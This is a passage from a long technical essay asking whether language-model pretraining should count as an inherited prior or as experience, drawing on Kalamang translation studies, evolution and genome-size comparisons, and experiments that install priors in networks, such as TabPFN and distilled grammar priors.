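| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list only | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Book's examples, word list, extra sentence pairs | 29,400 | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| Whole book, word list, extra sentence pairs | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |

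The explanations make up four fifths of the book, but the model did better with only a word list than with the explanations. Adding the explanations to the examples made no difference to translation into English. It seemed to improve translation into Kalamang by 3.6 points, but Aycock and colleagues found that vocabulary could account for this. Across all their prompts, the score rose with the share of the test's distinct words that appeared in the prompt, and the explanations contain some Kalamang words that the examples don't.

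They also trained NLLB, a small translation model, on the book's example sentences for an hour. It scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, about the same as Gemini did with the whole book.

Shaw and colleagues examined whether a human translator can use a grammar's explanations better than a model can. They chose Kanuri, a language of about 9.7 million speakers around Lake Chad. A linguist who knew almost no Kanuri translated 102 sentences after studying a 373-page grammar and a dictionary. The linguist scored 19.3 on chrF, while GPT-4.1 scored 17.7 with the same materials and 19.2 with only the dictionary and the grammar's example sentences. So the linguist didn't get much more out of the explanations than the model did, though the study tested only one linguist on one set of sentences.

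The Kanuri scores also suggest that the Kalamang scores overstate translation quality. The Kanuri test used longer, more natural sentences, such as advice on wearing gloves and safety glasses before using a grass cutter. Kanuri speakers rarely found the linguist's or the model's translations as fluent as a native speaker's.

Later work suggests that models can use grammatical information if someone first works out how it applies. Pei, Liu and colleagues (*Reasoning over Grammar*, 2026) gave models sentences in Xibe, spoken in China, and Chintang, spoken in Nepal. One prompt listed the dictionary entries and relevant grammar rules, while another arranged the same information as a step-by-step analysis of the sentence, with blanks for the model to fill in. The analysis raised chrF by up to 12 points on Chintang, but it came from sentence diagrams that linguists had already annotated. When Pei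 and colleagues trained models to write such analyses, the models learned the format but got much of the content wrong.

The models therefore learned mostly words from the Kalamang book, plus patterns they could copy from similar sentences. Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia (2026) likewise say in *SIEVE* that the task "emphasizes memorization more than compositional reasoning". This lowers the generalization difficulty in Chollet's formula, because a model has little to work out when a test sentence closely resembles an example.

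The model is still learning Kalamang from the book. Random labels did little harm in the familiar tasks that Min and colleagues used, but a Kalamang word list with its meanings shuffled would surely be useless, because the model has no other source for the correct meanings.

A model can also retain what it learns after the conversation ends. Asawa and colleagues had a model with 8 billion weights generate up to 16,000 practice questions from about 50,000 tokens of Kalamang material, and then trained the model on its own answers. Afterwards, it could translate about as well without the materials as it had with them in the prompt. The practice questions contained no new facts about Kalamang, so the extra training was needed only to move the same content into the weights.

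### Counting the words both ways

If pretraining is a prior, the model's experience of Kalamang is the 113,400 words in the longest of Aycock's prompts. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) puts the full textbook at 484,000 tokens. This is more than the usual 1.3 tokens per word, probably because that version includes formatting code and because models split unfamiliar words into many pieces.

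If pretraining is experience, we have to count everything the model was pretrained on as well as the grammar book. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* says Meta pretrained Llama 4 Maverick on about 22 trillion tokens of text and images. That is about 45 million times the length of the book, even if we count the book as 484,000 tokens.

The same choice applies to Tanzer, who came to the book with a native language and an education. Ten hours of reading at 150 words a minute is 90,000 words, or roughly one reading of the grammar. We don't know how many words Tanzer had heard and read before that, but a 25-year-old who heard 2 to 7 million words a year would have heard 50 to 175 million, and reading for an hour a day since the age of seven would add about 55 million more.

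| | Kalamang materials only | Materials plus all earlier language |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 113,000 words | about 17 trillion words |
| Human aged 25 | about 113,000 words | about 100 to 230 million words |

The 17 trillion figure is somewhat too high because it treats all of Maverick's tokens as text. The human and the model had the same amount of experience by the first count, but by the second the model had around 100,000 times as much, about the same ratio as between Llama 3 and a 13-year-old. The Kalamang materials are too small to affect either total in the second column.

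Tanzer and a model are less equal on the first count than they seem. Tanzer could go back to the materials for weeks and search the Internet, while a model normally gets one pass through the prompt before it answers. Reading the book also takes more than English. Visser wrote it to describe the language to linguists, so the examples use abbreviations, such as "3SG" for the third person singular, that a reader has to know or look up. Llama 4's pretraining text presumably contained many such abbreviations.

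*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* cites this experiment to support its view that networks match people in narrow comparisons. That seems right here, at least for short sentences, since the best models learned about as much from the same small body of new material as one educated adult did. They may still have needed their earlier training on trillions of tokens to do so, and the experiment can't rule this out because every model in it had already had that training.

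There are signs that learning Kalamang from the book depended on earlier training, though not only on the number of tokens. Given only the book's examples, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 30.8 when translating into Kalamang, while Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, scored 9.7. Meta pretrained Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion tokens, nearly twice as many as it used for Llama 4 Maverick, but Scout is a smaller model and learned less from the same book.

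The type of training also matters. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) had a Qwen model with 4 billion weights practise translating other little-known languages, with dictionary entries, example sentences and, where available, grammar passages in the prompt. They used the chrF score of each attempt as its reward. The model never practised Kalamang, but its English-to-Kalamang score rose from 25.6 to 34.6. When they instead used the same exercises to train the model to reproduce the correct translations, it did better on the practice languages but reached only 28.6 on Kalamang. Its scores on four other unpractised languages fell from between 15 and 18 to between 1 and 6.

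Thousands of exercises made one version of this model better at using the Kalamang material in its prompt. All three versions had the same material, so only a count of experience that starts from the random initial weights includes those exercises.

A more direct test would be to give the grammar book to a model trained on no more words than a child hears. It would probably fail, because the BabyLM models, which are trained on about that much text, can barely learn from a prompt. People can't take an equivalent test, because someone who knows no language can't read a grammar book.

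## Whether pretraining resembles evolution

The main argument for calling pretraining a prior compares it to evolution. Tanzer read the Kalamang grammar with a brain that evolution had shaped, and a count of the words a person has read or heard leaves out what evolution contributed. If pretraining does for a model what evolution did for people, we should count both as experience or neither.

Buckman compares gradient descent to evolution, and in-context learning to what a person learns in a lifetime. This would explain why pretraining needs so much data while a model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. It would also explain "catastrophic forgetting", in which training a network on one skill ruins another. People rarely lose a skill that suddenly, but species do lose abilities their ancestors had.

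### Karpathy's "crappy evolution"

In October 2025, Karpathy told Patel that he thinks of pretraining as "crappy evolution". He had been explaining why he is wary of comparing models with animals. A zebra runs after its mother within minutes of birth, so evolution must have built that ability in. Karpathy doesn't know how to rerun evolution, but developers can train a network to imitate Internet documents. That gives them a starting point with a lot of built-in knowledge, which they can then improve with reinforcement learning. He was calling pretraining a practical substitute for evolution, a weaker claim than saying the two work the same way.

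Patel objected that evolution has to pass everything through DNA, which has no room for the strength of every connection in a brain, whereas a model's weights are the finished brain. Evolution therefore seems to have found the algorithm by which people learn. "Evolution does not give us the knowledge, really," Patel said. He also suggested that the analogy might still hold if pretraining produces a better learner as well as a more knowledgeable one.

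Karpathy thought Patel was right to push back. He answered that pretraining does two unrelated things: it stores knowledge, and it builds "little circuits and algorithms" for things like in-context learning, because the text contains so many patterns to complete. Only the circuits resemble what Patel thinks people get from evolution. Karpathy suspects that the knowledge even hinders models, since agents do badly on tasks unlike anything on the Internet and might do better if they had less knowledge. Without that knowledge, a model would be what he calls a "cognitive core", containing only the methods for solving problems.

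Calling pretraining a prior would be much easier to defend if it produced only a core ability to learn, because that core would contain little about any particular task. But it isn't clear how far the ability to learn can be separated from knowledge of the world. The network that Garg and colleagues trained could fit linear rules without having been trained on any text, so a narrow ability to learn can exist without such knowledge. Learning a card game from a page of rules is harder to divide up, because it takes English and some idea of what a turn is, and either of those could be called knowledge or part of the ability to learn.

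### The size of a genome and the size of a model

Patel put the DNA at three gigabytes, which is too high. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. There are four possibilities for each, so each can store two bits:

$$3.1 \times 10^9 \times 2 \text{ bits} = 6.2 \times 10^9 \text{ bits} \approx 0.8 \text{ gigabytes}$$

*Lost in translation*, a paper on how far brains can share the same structure, also puts the human genome at about 6 billion bits, roughly what a compact disc holds. Patel probably counted a whole byte for each base pair, as a text file of the sequence would use. Each person has two copies of the genome, but they are nearly identical, so the second adds little information.

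A model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes, about 180 times as much as the genome. Patel's figure for the genome's size would make the ratio only 47, so correcting that figure strengthens his objection. Buckman concedes that developers may be putting more information into weights than DNA contains.

Both numbers are capacities, and neither the genome nor the model uses its full capacity for what is relevant here. Much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain. Developers can often round a model's weights to 4 bits with little loss in performance, which would reduce the 140 gigabytes to 35, still about 45 times the size of the genome.

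A small file doesn't guarantee a good learner either, because learning ability depends on what the file contains. The smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million weights, would be about a third the size of the 0.8-gigabyte genome, yet models of roughly that size, such as those in the BabyLM Challenge, can barely learn from a prompt.

Patel's other comparison, between what a model stores per token in pretraining and in its context window, uses correct arithmetic. For the version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, the pretraining figure is

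$$\frac{70 \times 10^9 \times 16 \text{ bits}}{15 \times 10^{12} \text{ tokens}} \approx 0.075 \text{ bits per token}$$

When the model runs, each of its 80 layers stores two lists of 1,024 numbers for every token in the window, at 2 bytes a number. That comes to 327,680 bytes, or 320 kilobytes, per token, which gives Patel's ratio of about 35 million.

The two figures measure different things. The first is the size of the weights divided by the length of the text, so it is an upper limit on the average amount stored per token. It would halve if Meta trained the same model on twice as much text, even though the model would probably know more. The second, 320 kilobytes, is working space, and most of what it holds comes from the weights and the surrounding text.

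A token itself contains little information. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to specify any one of them. A prompt therefore supplies at most 17 bits per token, about 230 times the ceiling for pretraining. This ratio is far smaller than 35 million, but it is still large enough to fit Karpathy's description of the weights as a hazy recollection.

### The genomic bottleneck

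The human genome is far too small to list every connection in the brain, a mismatch that the neuroscientist Anthony Zador called the "genomic bottleneck". In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) assumes a brain of $10^{11}$ neurons with 1,000 connections each. Specifying the target of one connection takes $\log_2 10^{11} \approx 37$ bits, so a full list of all $10^{14}$ connections would take $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ bits, around 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. The genome of the worm *C. elegans* has ample room to list every connection between the worm's 302 neurons, but a human genome has to contain rules for growing a brain instead. Even a rule as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire up any number of neurons.

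This supports Patel's claim that people can't inherit knowledge as a list of connection strengths. But short rules can also produce specific behaviour. Zador cites two species of deer mice that dig burrows of different lengths and shapes. Pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. In other cases, animals inherit only a readiness to learn. When young rats first explore outside the nest, some of their brain cells already respond to particular places, but which place each cell responds to depends on where the rat has been.

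*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) also describes the genome as holding both innate priors and our learning mechanisms. So Patel's claim about knowledge is too strong for mice, though it is closer to true for people. *A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent* suggests that people learn about 99.9% of what they know during their lives. That figure is a rough guess about connection strengths, and it doesn't measure how useful the inherited part is.

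Zador had noticed the problem of classifying training before GPT-3 existed. Training a network has to do the work of both evolution and an animal's own learning, so he thought "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate, or inaccurate, a name for it as "supervised learning". But he noted that developers who reuse a trained network for a new task carry over most or all of its connections, while animals pass on only what fits in their genome. Zador suspects that this limit favours general rules, which are more likely to work in new situations. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, so evolution could have given us a larger one, and the limit may even be useful.

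Evolution also gets very little information from each life. Chollet notes this low bandwidth in a footnote to his 2019 paper. An animal's life affects natural selection mainly through the number of offspring it leaves. If that number is between 0 and 7, it supplies at most 3 bits, whatever the animal saw or learned. Zador puts the number of individuals involved in the quadrillions. Dividing the genome's 6.2 billion bits among one quadrillion lives gives a rough average of six millionths of a bit per life. In pretraining, by contrast, every stretch of text helps adjust all the weights.

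### Testing the bottleneck

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested Zador's idea by using small networks as the genome of a larger one. A small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so it can generate all the weights of the large network. The researchers trained the large network briefly, fitted the small ones to its weights, used the small networks to generate a new large network, and repeated the cycle 500 times.

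The large network for recognizing handwritten digits had 636,010 adjustable numbers, and its "genome" had 1,973. A newly generated network recognized 94% of the digits before any training of its own, compared with 98% for a fully trained one. A network generated from a genome of 613 numbers recognized 79%, where guessing would give 10%.

A narrow bottleneck can therefore pass on a nearly finished skill, but in this experiment it did not produce a faster learner. On photographs of objects such as cats and airplanes, a network with a 92-fold smaller genome started at 76% accuracy, then improved along the same curve as a network that had started from random weights, as if it had begun further along. This is a problem for Patel's argument from the size of the genome, because a narrow bottleneck doesn't by itself turn knowledge into a learning algorithm. What gets through depends on what is rewarded,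 and here the researchers rewarded performance at birth.

The researchers also tested whether an inherited network helps with a different task:

| Inherited from | New task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | Pictures of clothing | Slower than starting from random weights |
| Photographs, all nine layers | House numbers | As good as copying the full weights, with 92 times fewer numbers |
| Photographs, first layer only | House numbers | 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data, against 4.8 for copying that layer's weights directly |
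| Photographs, last two layers only | House numbers | Slower than starting from random weights |

Early layers tend to detect simple visual features that are useful for many kinds of picture, while late layers are more specific to the original task. Compression helped most with the early layers. It also helped networks that controlled a simulated running animal. Networks without a bottleneck often learned to tumble or slide on their backs, and they adapted slowly when the researchers raised gravity by 50%. The compressed networks learned to run normally and adapted faster.

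Two later papers give more support to the idea that a process like evolution makes learning easier. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) finds that networks generated from a compressed code solve equally hard tasks more efficiently, and that their advantage grows as the tasks get harder. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (Midler and Pan Vazquez, 2025) concludes that evolution speeds up later learning.

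This is some evidence for Zador's view that discarding detail can leave something more general, and it gives Karpathy a reason to hope for a cognitive core. It is weaker evidence about evolution, because in the experiment by Shuvaev and colleagues, whatever the large network learned went back into its genome. A mouse that learns to find food in a barn doesn't store that knowledge in its DNA, and they acknowledge that this part of the experiment is biologically unrealistic.

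### Whether evolution explains fast learning

Sutskever doubts that inherited knowledge explains why people need so little data. In November 2025, he told Patel that evolution has given us "a small amount of the most useful information possible". He thinks the case for inherited knowledge is strong for vision, hearing and movement, which our ancestors needed for many millions of years. People can learn to drive in about ten hours, but they start with excellent eyesight. Sutskever believes that at five he could recognize cars well enough for driving, even though children that age spend most of their time at home and see little variety.

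That explanation doesn't work for mathematics or programming, because neither existed until recently. Sutskever takes people's ability to learn them as a sign that humans "might have just better machine learning, period". He also included language, with less emphasis, but it is a weaker example because people have been speaking for much longer than they have been programming.

If Sutskever is right, we can't excuse the amount of mathematics and code in a model's training data by saying that people inherited the equivalent. But evolution is still part of the explanation, because if people have a better learning algorithm, it presumably evolved. He gives a good reason to think that nobody inherits knowledge of programming, but we could still inherit a way of learning, as Patel holds. People also bring some relevant priors to mathematics, such as core knowledge of number and space. These would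 help with counting, though it is hard to see how they would help much with calculus.

Sutskever also suggested that evolution may have given people emotions that act like a value function, the part of a reinforcement learning system that estimates how well things are going before the final result comes in. This would be distinct from both knowledge and a learning algorithm. A learner driver has this kind of feedback from the start and can notice a bad turn without a teacher. Sutskever also described a man who stopped feeling emotions after brain damage. The man was still articulate and could solve little puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever thought pretraining might be able to supply something like a value function, but he wasn't sure.

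### Evolution as a search for designs

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with a view to AI safety, thinks that people who compare evolution with pretraining have matched it to the wrong stage. He likens it to a search over network architectures, training settings and reward functions, which developers choose before training begins. A convolutional network, whose wiring suits images, will learn very different things from a fully connected network trained on the same pictures. Yet nobody would say that choosing a convolutional network is a form of pretraining. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes proposes another set of pairs, with a game-playing program as his example:

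| Human intelligence | Artificial intelligence |
|---|---|
| Genome | The code for training and running the network |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained network |

On this view, pretraining is experience. The table leaves out evolution because engineers have taken over its role. Byrnes argues that people have designed every well-known learning algorithm, and he expects this to continue. Automated search is useful for finding programs that take little compute to run but are too complicated to write by hand, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms, by contrast, take a lot of compute to run but rest on a few simple principles.

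Byrnes acknowledges that GPT-3 is an awkward case for him, because it came out of an automated search and can, in a sense, learn from its prompt. He doubts that this is the right kind of learning for general intelligence. In a March 2026 post, *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he argues that a model with frozen weights cannot imitate an algorithm that changes its weights over millions of steps. A reader replied that a model can leave itself notes as it works.

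In-context learning is still a form of learning that nobody programmed into the model, even if Byrnes is right about its limits. The networks that von Oswald and colleagues trained on regression problems came to implement gradient descent through training alone. Byrnes's table fits the storing of knowledge well, but it leaves out the emergence of a learning algorithm during training, the part of pretraining that most resembles evolution.

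Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, also compares training with lifetime learning, in a discussion of what evolution can tell us about the goals of future AI systems. He argues that evolution changes how people think indirectly, through genes that shape how they learn, while gradient descent directly changes the network that does the thinking, as learning changes a brain. He adds that brains and large networks both have enormous numbers of adjustable connections, while the genome has comparatively few parameters.

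In *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, Chemla and Nefdt (2024) find something like evolution in AI, but between models. They estimate that laboratories and startups have tested millions of language models over the last few decades. Developers keep and improve the designs that do well on benchmarks and abandon the rest. This selection produced the designs of BERT, Llama and GPT-4, while training produced their weights. Benchmarks that began as neutral tests become part of the selection because developers choose or adjust the next models to pass them.

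Largely papers and code pass from one generation of models to the next in this way. They are tiny compared with the weights and match the genome much more closely than the weights do. The process is less blind than natural selection, since engineers often have reasons for what they try. Still, Chemla and Nefdt are right that random initial weights are not an unbiased starting point, because the network around them comes from a long search for designs that handle language well. The network's success therefore doesn't show that a learner without any bias towards language could do the same.

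If the selection of model designs already corresponds to evolution, pretraining can't fill the whole of that role too, which counts against calling it a prior. A new model with a carefully selected design still starts with random weights and has to be trained on trillions of tokens.

### Timescale, and Amodei's middle position

The sheer amount of text does make pretraining look longer than a lifetime. Reading Llama 3's 11.5 trillion words at 150 words a minute, without sleep, would take about 146,000 years. That is roughly 2,000 human lifetimes, but it is less than the age of our species and a tiny fraction of the 500 million years since the first vertebrates. Evolution also worked on huge numbers of animals in parallel, so the true difference is far larger. (Some forecasters use evolution to estimate the computation that human-level AI might need, which is a different comparison.)

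van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro, in *The Darwinian mind of the machine* (2026), estimate that a person would need 2,855 years of continuous reading to get through GPT-3's training text. They think this approaches the timescale on which cognitive abilities evolve. It doesn't come close, since 2,855 years is only about a hundred human generations.

They also argue that training is literally a kind of evolution. In their account, the random initial weights supply variation, each step of gradient descent is a small mutation, and a model "survives" if it predicts text well. But they define evolution as blind variation and selection acting on populations across generations. Pretraining doesn't meet that definition, because it normally adjusts a single network and the algorithm calculates each step to reduce the error.

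Buckman has a better argument for the similarity. Under certain assumptions, the traits of an evolving population change, on average, in the direction that most increases fitness. Evolution is then a slow and wasteful way of following a gradient. This is a good reason to regard evolution and training as two forms of optimization. However, an animal that gets better at finding food through practice also improves by small steps, so the argument doesn't show that training resembles evolution more than it resembles ordinary learning.

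In *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in transformers*, Ku, Griffiths and Chan point out that genetic evolution adapts a species to things that stay the same over generations, while adapting within a lifetime is more useful in a changeable environment. Similarly, a transformer can store lasting regularities in its weights and use its context for details specific to the current prompt. This is a helpful way to think about why both loops exist. For example, English grammar belongs in the weights and the rules of a new card game belong in the context. But a child learns English grammar by listening to people, not from DNA, and keeps it for life. A model's weights therefore hold the kind of thing that people learn slowly as well as the kind of thing they inherit.

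Amodei places pretraining between human evolution and learning within a lifetime. In February 2026, he told Patel that the human brain starts with its regions already connected to inputs and outputs, while a language model starts with random weights. Pretraining therefore has to make up for the missing evolution and also teach what a person would learn in childhood. He places reinforcement learning in the same range and in-context learning between long-term and short-term human learning, so each stage of a model falls between two human stages and matches neither.

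This fits the evidence better than Buckman's one-to-one pairing, but it doesn't tell us how much of pretraining to count as the model's experience. Suppose nearly all of Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens made up for evolution, and the remaining 100 million taught it what a child learns. It would then be about as efficient a learner as a child. If half of the tokens taught it what a child learns, it would be tens of thousands of times less efficient. Nobody knows how to measure the split, and there may not be a single right answer, since the same sentence can serve both purposes.

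### Who did the learning

The analogy is weakest on the source of the information. Every useful rule in the genome had to arise by chance and then survive, whereas pretraining text contains what people have already found out. A model can learn from a web page about bridge what generations of players concluded, without playing thousands of hands. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro describe this environment as a static archive of human thought. That description fits poorly with their claim that training is evolution, because species don't adapt by using records of how other species solved the same problem.

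Humans do something similar through culture, and Pope roughly estimates how much difference this makes. If a brain makes two small changes a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes one step. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learn reaches the next generation, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. The inputs are guesses, and a change in a brain isn't really the same unit as a step of evolution. But the calculation shows why a store of human writing is so much more valuable to a learner than an equally large record of births and deaths.

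We normally count what a child gets from culture as experience. That includes a lesson about fractions, even though mathematicians worked out the rules long ago. By the same standard, a model that reads a textbook on fractions gains experience of them. Other people did the original learning, which makes pretraining less like evolution and is no reason to exclude the textbook from the model's experience.

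Sutton also objects to comparing pretraining to evolution, because he denies that imitating text is learning from experience. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports a lecture in which he showed a video of a baby crawling around and examining its toys. The baby produces new knowledge by acting, whereas a language model trains on data that people have already produced. Sutton argued that truly intelligent AI would need a continually growing source of data from experience.

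Karpathy replies that babies and animals are a misleading model because evolution has already given them so much of their ability. He thinks that much of what looks like learning in a young animal is the brain maturing. He says Sutton wants to build animals, while today's developers are building "ghosts" that imitate what people have written. Sutton and Karpathy both think that imitating text has no close counterpart in animals. Sutton therefore wants to look for another method, whereas Karpathy doesn't expect human learning to be a good guide to language models.

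Sutton's objection doesn't support calling pretraining a prior, because it depends on a narrow sense of experience that also excludes much of what happens in a classroom. In the wider sense, a textbook counts as experience for both the child and the model. The best case for treating part of pretraining as a prior is still Karpathy's second product, the circuits for learning, because they help with tasks that the text never mentioned. The knowledge is closer to an education. But a developer can't count the knowledge as experience and leave out the circuits by dividing up the text, because the same passage can contribute to both. A worked example about fractions can teach a model the rule for adding them and also give it practice in following an example.

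## Experiments that install or remove prior knowledge

Researchers can avoid dividing up ordinary pretraining text by creating training data intended to give a network a particular prior, then measuring how it responds to new data. They can also prevent a learner from using some of its prior knowledge.

### Networks trained on a chosen prior

Suppose a bag contains equal numbers of ordinary coins and coins with two heads. Someone draws a coin, flips it three times and gets three heads. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the coin has two heads is 8 in 9, and the chance of a fourth head is 17 in 18, or about 94%. A network could give the same answer without using Bayes' rule or even representing the two kinds of coin. If it were trained on millions of sequences from such bags, it would only have to learn that about 94% of those that begin with three heads continue with a fourth.

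Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) turned this into a general method in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* and called the result a prior-data fitted network. A researcher writes a program that generates random tasks, and the frequency of each kind of task is the prior. At each training step, the program generates a new task and a small dataset for it, then hides some of the answers. The network predicts the hidden answers from the rest of the dataset.

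Let $D$ be the visible data, $x$ a question and $y$ its hidden answer. Training minimizes the average of $-\log q(y \mid x, D)$, where $q$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. Write $p$ for the true probability of each answer given $x$ and $D$, under the program that generates the tasks. Then the average for a given $x$ and $D$ is

$$-\sum_y p \log q \;=\; -\sum_y p \log p \;+\; \sum_y p \log \frac{p}{q}$$

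The network has no effect on the first term on the right. The second term is never negative, and it is zero only if $q$ equals $p$. The best possible network therefore outputs $p$, which is

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, t)\; p(t \mid D)\; dt$$

where $t$ is a task. This is the Bayesian prediction, with tasks in place of the concepts that Xie and colleagues used for prompts.

A real network only approximates this. Müller and colleagues tested theirs on Gaussian processes, a flexible way of fitting curves for which the exact Bayesian answer is known, and its predictions were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) finds that the match gets worse with more task dimensions and more components in the prior. *Universal priors* (2026) describes a stricter test, on problems where even the exact Bayesian method makes sizeable errors.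 The network's answers stayed very close to the Bayesian ones there too, so it wasn't just finding the right answer by another method.

For most priors, the exact calculation would take far too long. On one such problem, the network came closer to the correct prediction than the standard approximations did, and it was over 200 times as fast, not counting the time spent training it.

Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, applied the method to tables, such as a spreadsheet of patients with a column for the diagnosis. To make each artificial table, their program generates a random web of causes and effects, feeds random numbers through it, and records the values at some points in the web as columns. They trained the network, TabPFN, on about 100 million of these tables for two weeks on eight graphics cards.

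TabPFN reads the complete rows of a real table as context and predicts the missing entries in the other rows, without changing its weights. On classification tables with up to 10,000 rows, it took 2.8 seconds to outperform a combination of the strongest existing methods that had been tuned for four hours. The table below compares it with CatBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, on 57 real datasets. Scores range from 0, the worst result of any method on a dataset, to 1, the best.

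| Task | TabPFN | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a category, default settings | 0.939 | 0.752 |
| Predicting a category, tuned | 0.952 | 0.822 |
| Predicting a number, default settings | 0.923 | 0.872 |
| Predicting a number, tuned | 0.968 | 0.875 |

CatBoost still outperformed TabPFN on some datasets. A prior can help only if real tables resemble the artificial ones. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reports that older methods perform as well as these models in medicine. Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN, now recommends a newer version for tables of up to 50,000 rows.

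This is the clearest sense in which training produces a prior. Hollmann and colleagues wrote down a distribution over tables in advance, and the trained network analyses a new table roughly as a Bayesian with that prior would. But the training still has a cost. Two weeks is 336 hours, or 84 times the four hours allowed for tuning. If we charge the training, TabPFN saves time only for people who, between them, have more than about 84 tables to analyse. (This is a rough figure because the methods ran on different hardware.)

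The number of artificial tables is a poor measure of how much TabPFN learned from them. One program generated all of them from random numbers, so TabPFN can't have learned more about real tables than its developers put into that program. Chollet's experience term $E$ could still be large if we count experience from when the weights were random, because the network may have had to see the same patterns millions of times to learn them.

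### A prior over grammars

In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) tried to install a prior that would help a network learn a language from as little data as a child gets. They began with formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule. One language consists of AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. An existing Bayesian program can learn many of these languages from ten or fewer examples because its prior favours rules with short descriptions, but it is too slow to learn from millions of words of English.

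McCoy and Griffiths wrote a similar prior and drew 25,000 formal languages from it. For each language, they made a copy of their network, trained the copy on between 10 and 200 strings, and tested it on other strings from the same language. They then adjusted the original network so that its next copy would learn better:

$$M_{i+1} = M_i - \gamma \, \nabla_{M_i} L(M_i')$$

$M_i$ is the original network's weights after $i$ languages, $M_i'$ is the trained copy, $L$ is the copy's error on the test strings, and $\gamma$ is the step size. This procedure improves the original network only as a starting point for learning, whereas ordinary training reduces the network's own error.

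When tested on 56 new formal languages, the resulting network needed about as few examples as the Bayesian program. The same architecture with random initial weights needed about ten times as many. When McCoy and Griffiths removed recursion, the repeating or nesting of patterns, from the 25,000 languages, the network got worse at learning new languages that use recursion. This suggests they had installed the prior they intended.

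They then trained the network on 8.6 million words that English-speaking parents had said to their children, roughly one to four years' worth at Gilkerson's rates. It reached a perplexity of 19.66, equivalent to choosing each next word from about 20 equally likely ones, compared with 19.75 for the network that started from random weights. The prior helped more in some cases when there was less training text, and with recursive sentences such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". The two networks did equally well on grammar in plausible sentences without recursion.

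So a prior that cut the number of examples needed for formal languages by nine tenths made very little difference for English. This isn't too surprising, since the formal languages had at most ten symbols and the English text had a vocabulary of about 17,000 words. An installed prior can therefore be strong and still differ from a child's.

Ordinary pretraining on the same 25,000 languages worked substantially worse, so whether training produces a useful prior depends on the training objective as well as the data. In an earlier version of the paper, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) describe pretraining as learning and their own method as learning to learn. This distinction is hard to apply to other methods. For example, they classify prior-data fitted networks as learning, while Müller and colleagues say that theirs learn to learn.

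### Whether a good starting point is a prior

In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) deny that McCoy and Griffiths's method installs a prior. They argue that a Bayesian prior is a distribution over hypotheses that keeps influencing the learner as data come in. McCoy and Griffiths supply only favourable initial weights, after which the network just minimizes its error on the training strings.

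If that is right, the benefit should wear off with further training. With 10 or 100 training strings, McCoy and Griffiths had stopped after 6 to 15 passes. Well and colleagues continued for 55 passes and found that the network came to fit the training strings better and new strings worse. This happened to some extent in all 56 languages. A Bayesian learner normally resists such overfitting however long it trains.

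They also objected to the scoring, which considered only the 25 most frequent strings in each language. In one language, every string is a run of As followed by an equal number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings, the longest of which had 16 As, the network got a perfect score. It had clearly learned something beyond its examples, because it could tell where a string should end for up to 38 As, but it failed on longer strings, so it hadn't learned to count. The Bayesian program had found the rule and could handle any number of As. Training the network on 100,000 strings only raised its limit to 45.

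Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, find that training a network on formal languages builds mechanisms such as counters, which the network then uses on new tasks. Training on one well-chosen language can help as much as training on 5,000, which would be odd if the network were learning a distribution over languages.

Both counters and favourable weights qualify as priors under the broad definition. The objection matters more if the weights will change again. Fine-tuning could make a language model lose what it gained from pretraining, much as the network in this experiment lost its prior. Reading a prompt can't remove the prior in this way, because the weights stay fixed.

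### Brackets before English

Other researchers use ordinary next-token training for both stages, but start with text that contains no human language. In *Injecting structural hints*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023) trained networks first on formal languages and then on limited amounts of English, Japanese or Basque. They describe the first stage as giving the learner a structural bias.

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, measured how much less natural text a model needs if it first trains on an artificial language. Their most effective language consists of many kinds of brackets, each of which must eventually close, though pairs may cross, as in "([{])}". They trained a model with one billion weights briefly on these strings and then on English web text. It needed 33% fewer tokens in total (1.10 billion instead of 1.63 billion) to predict English as well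 as an identical model trained only on English. They calculated that each token of brackets replaced about 17 tokens of English.

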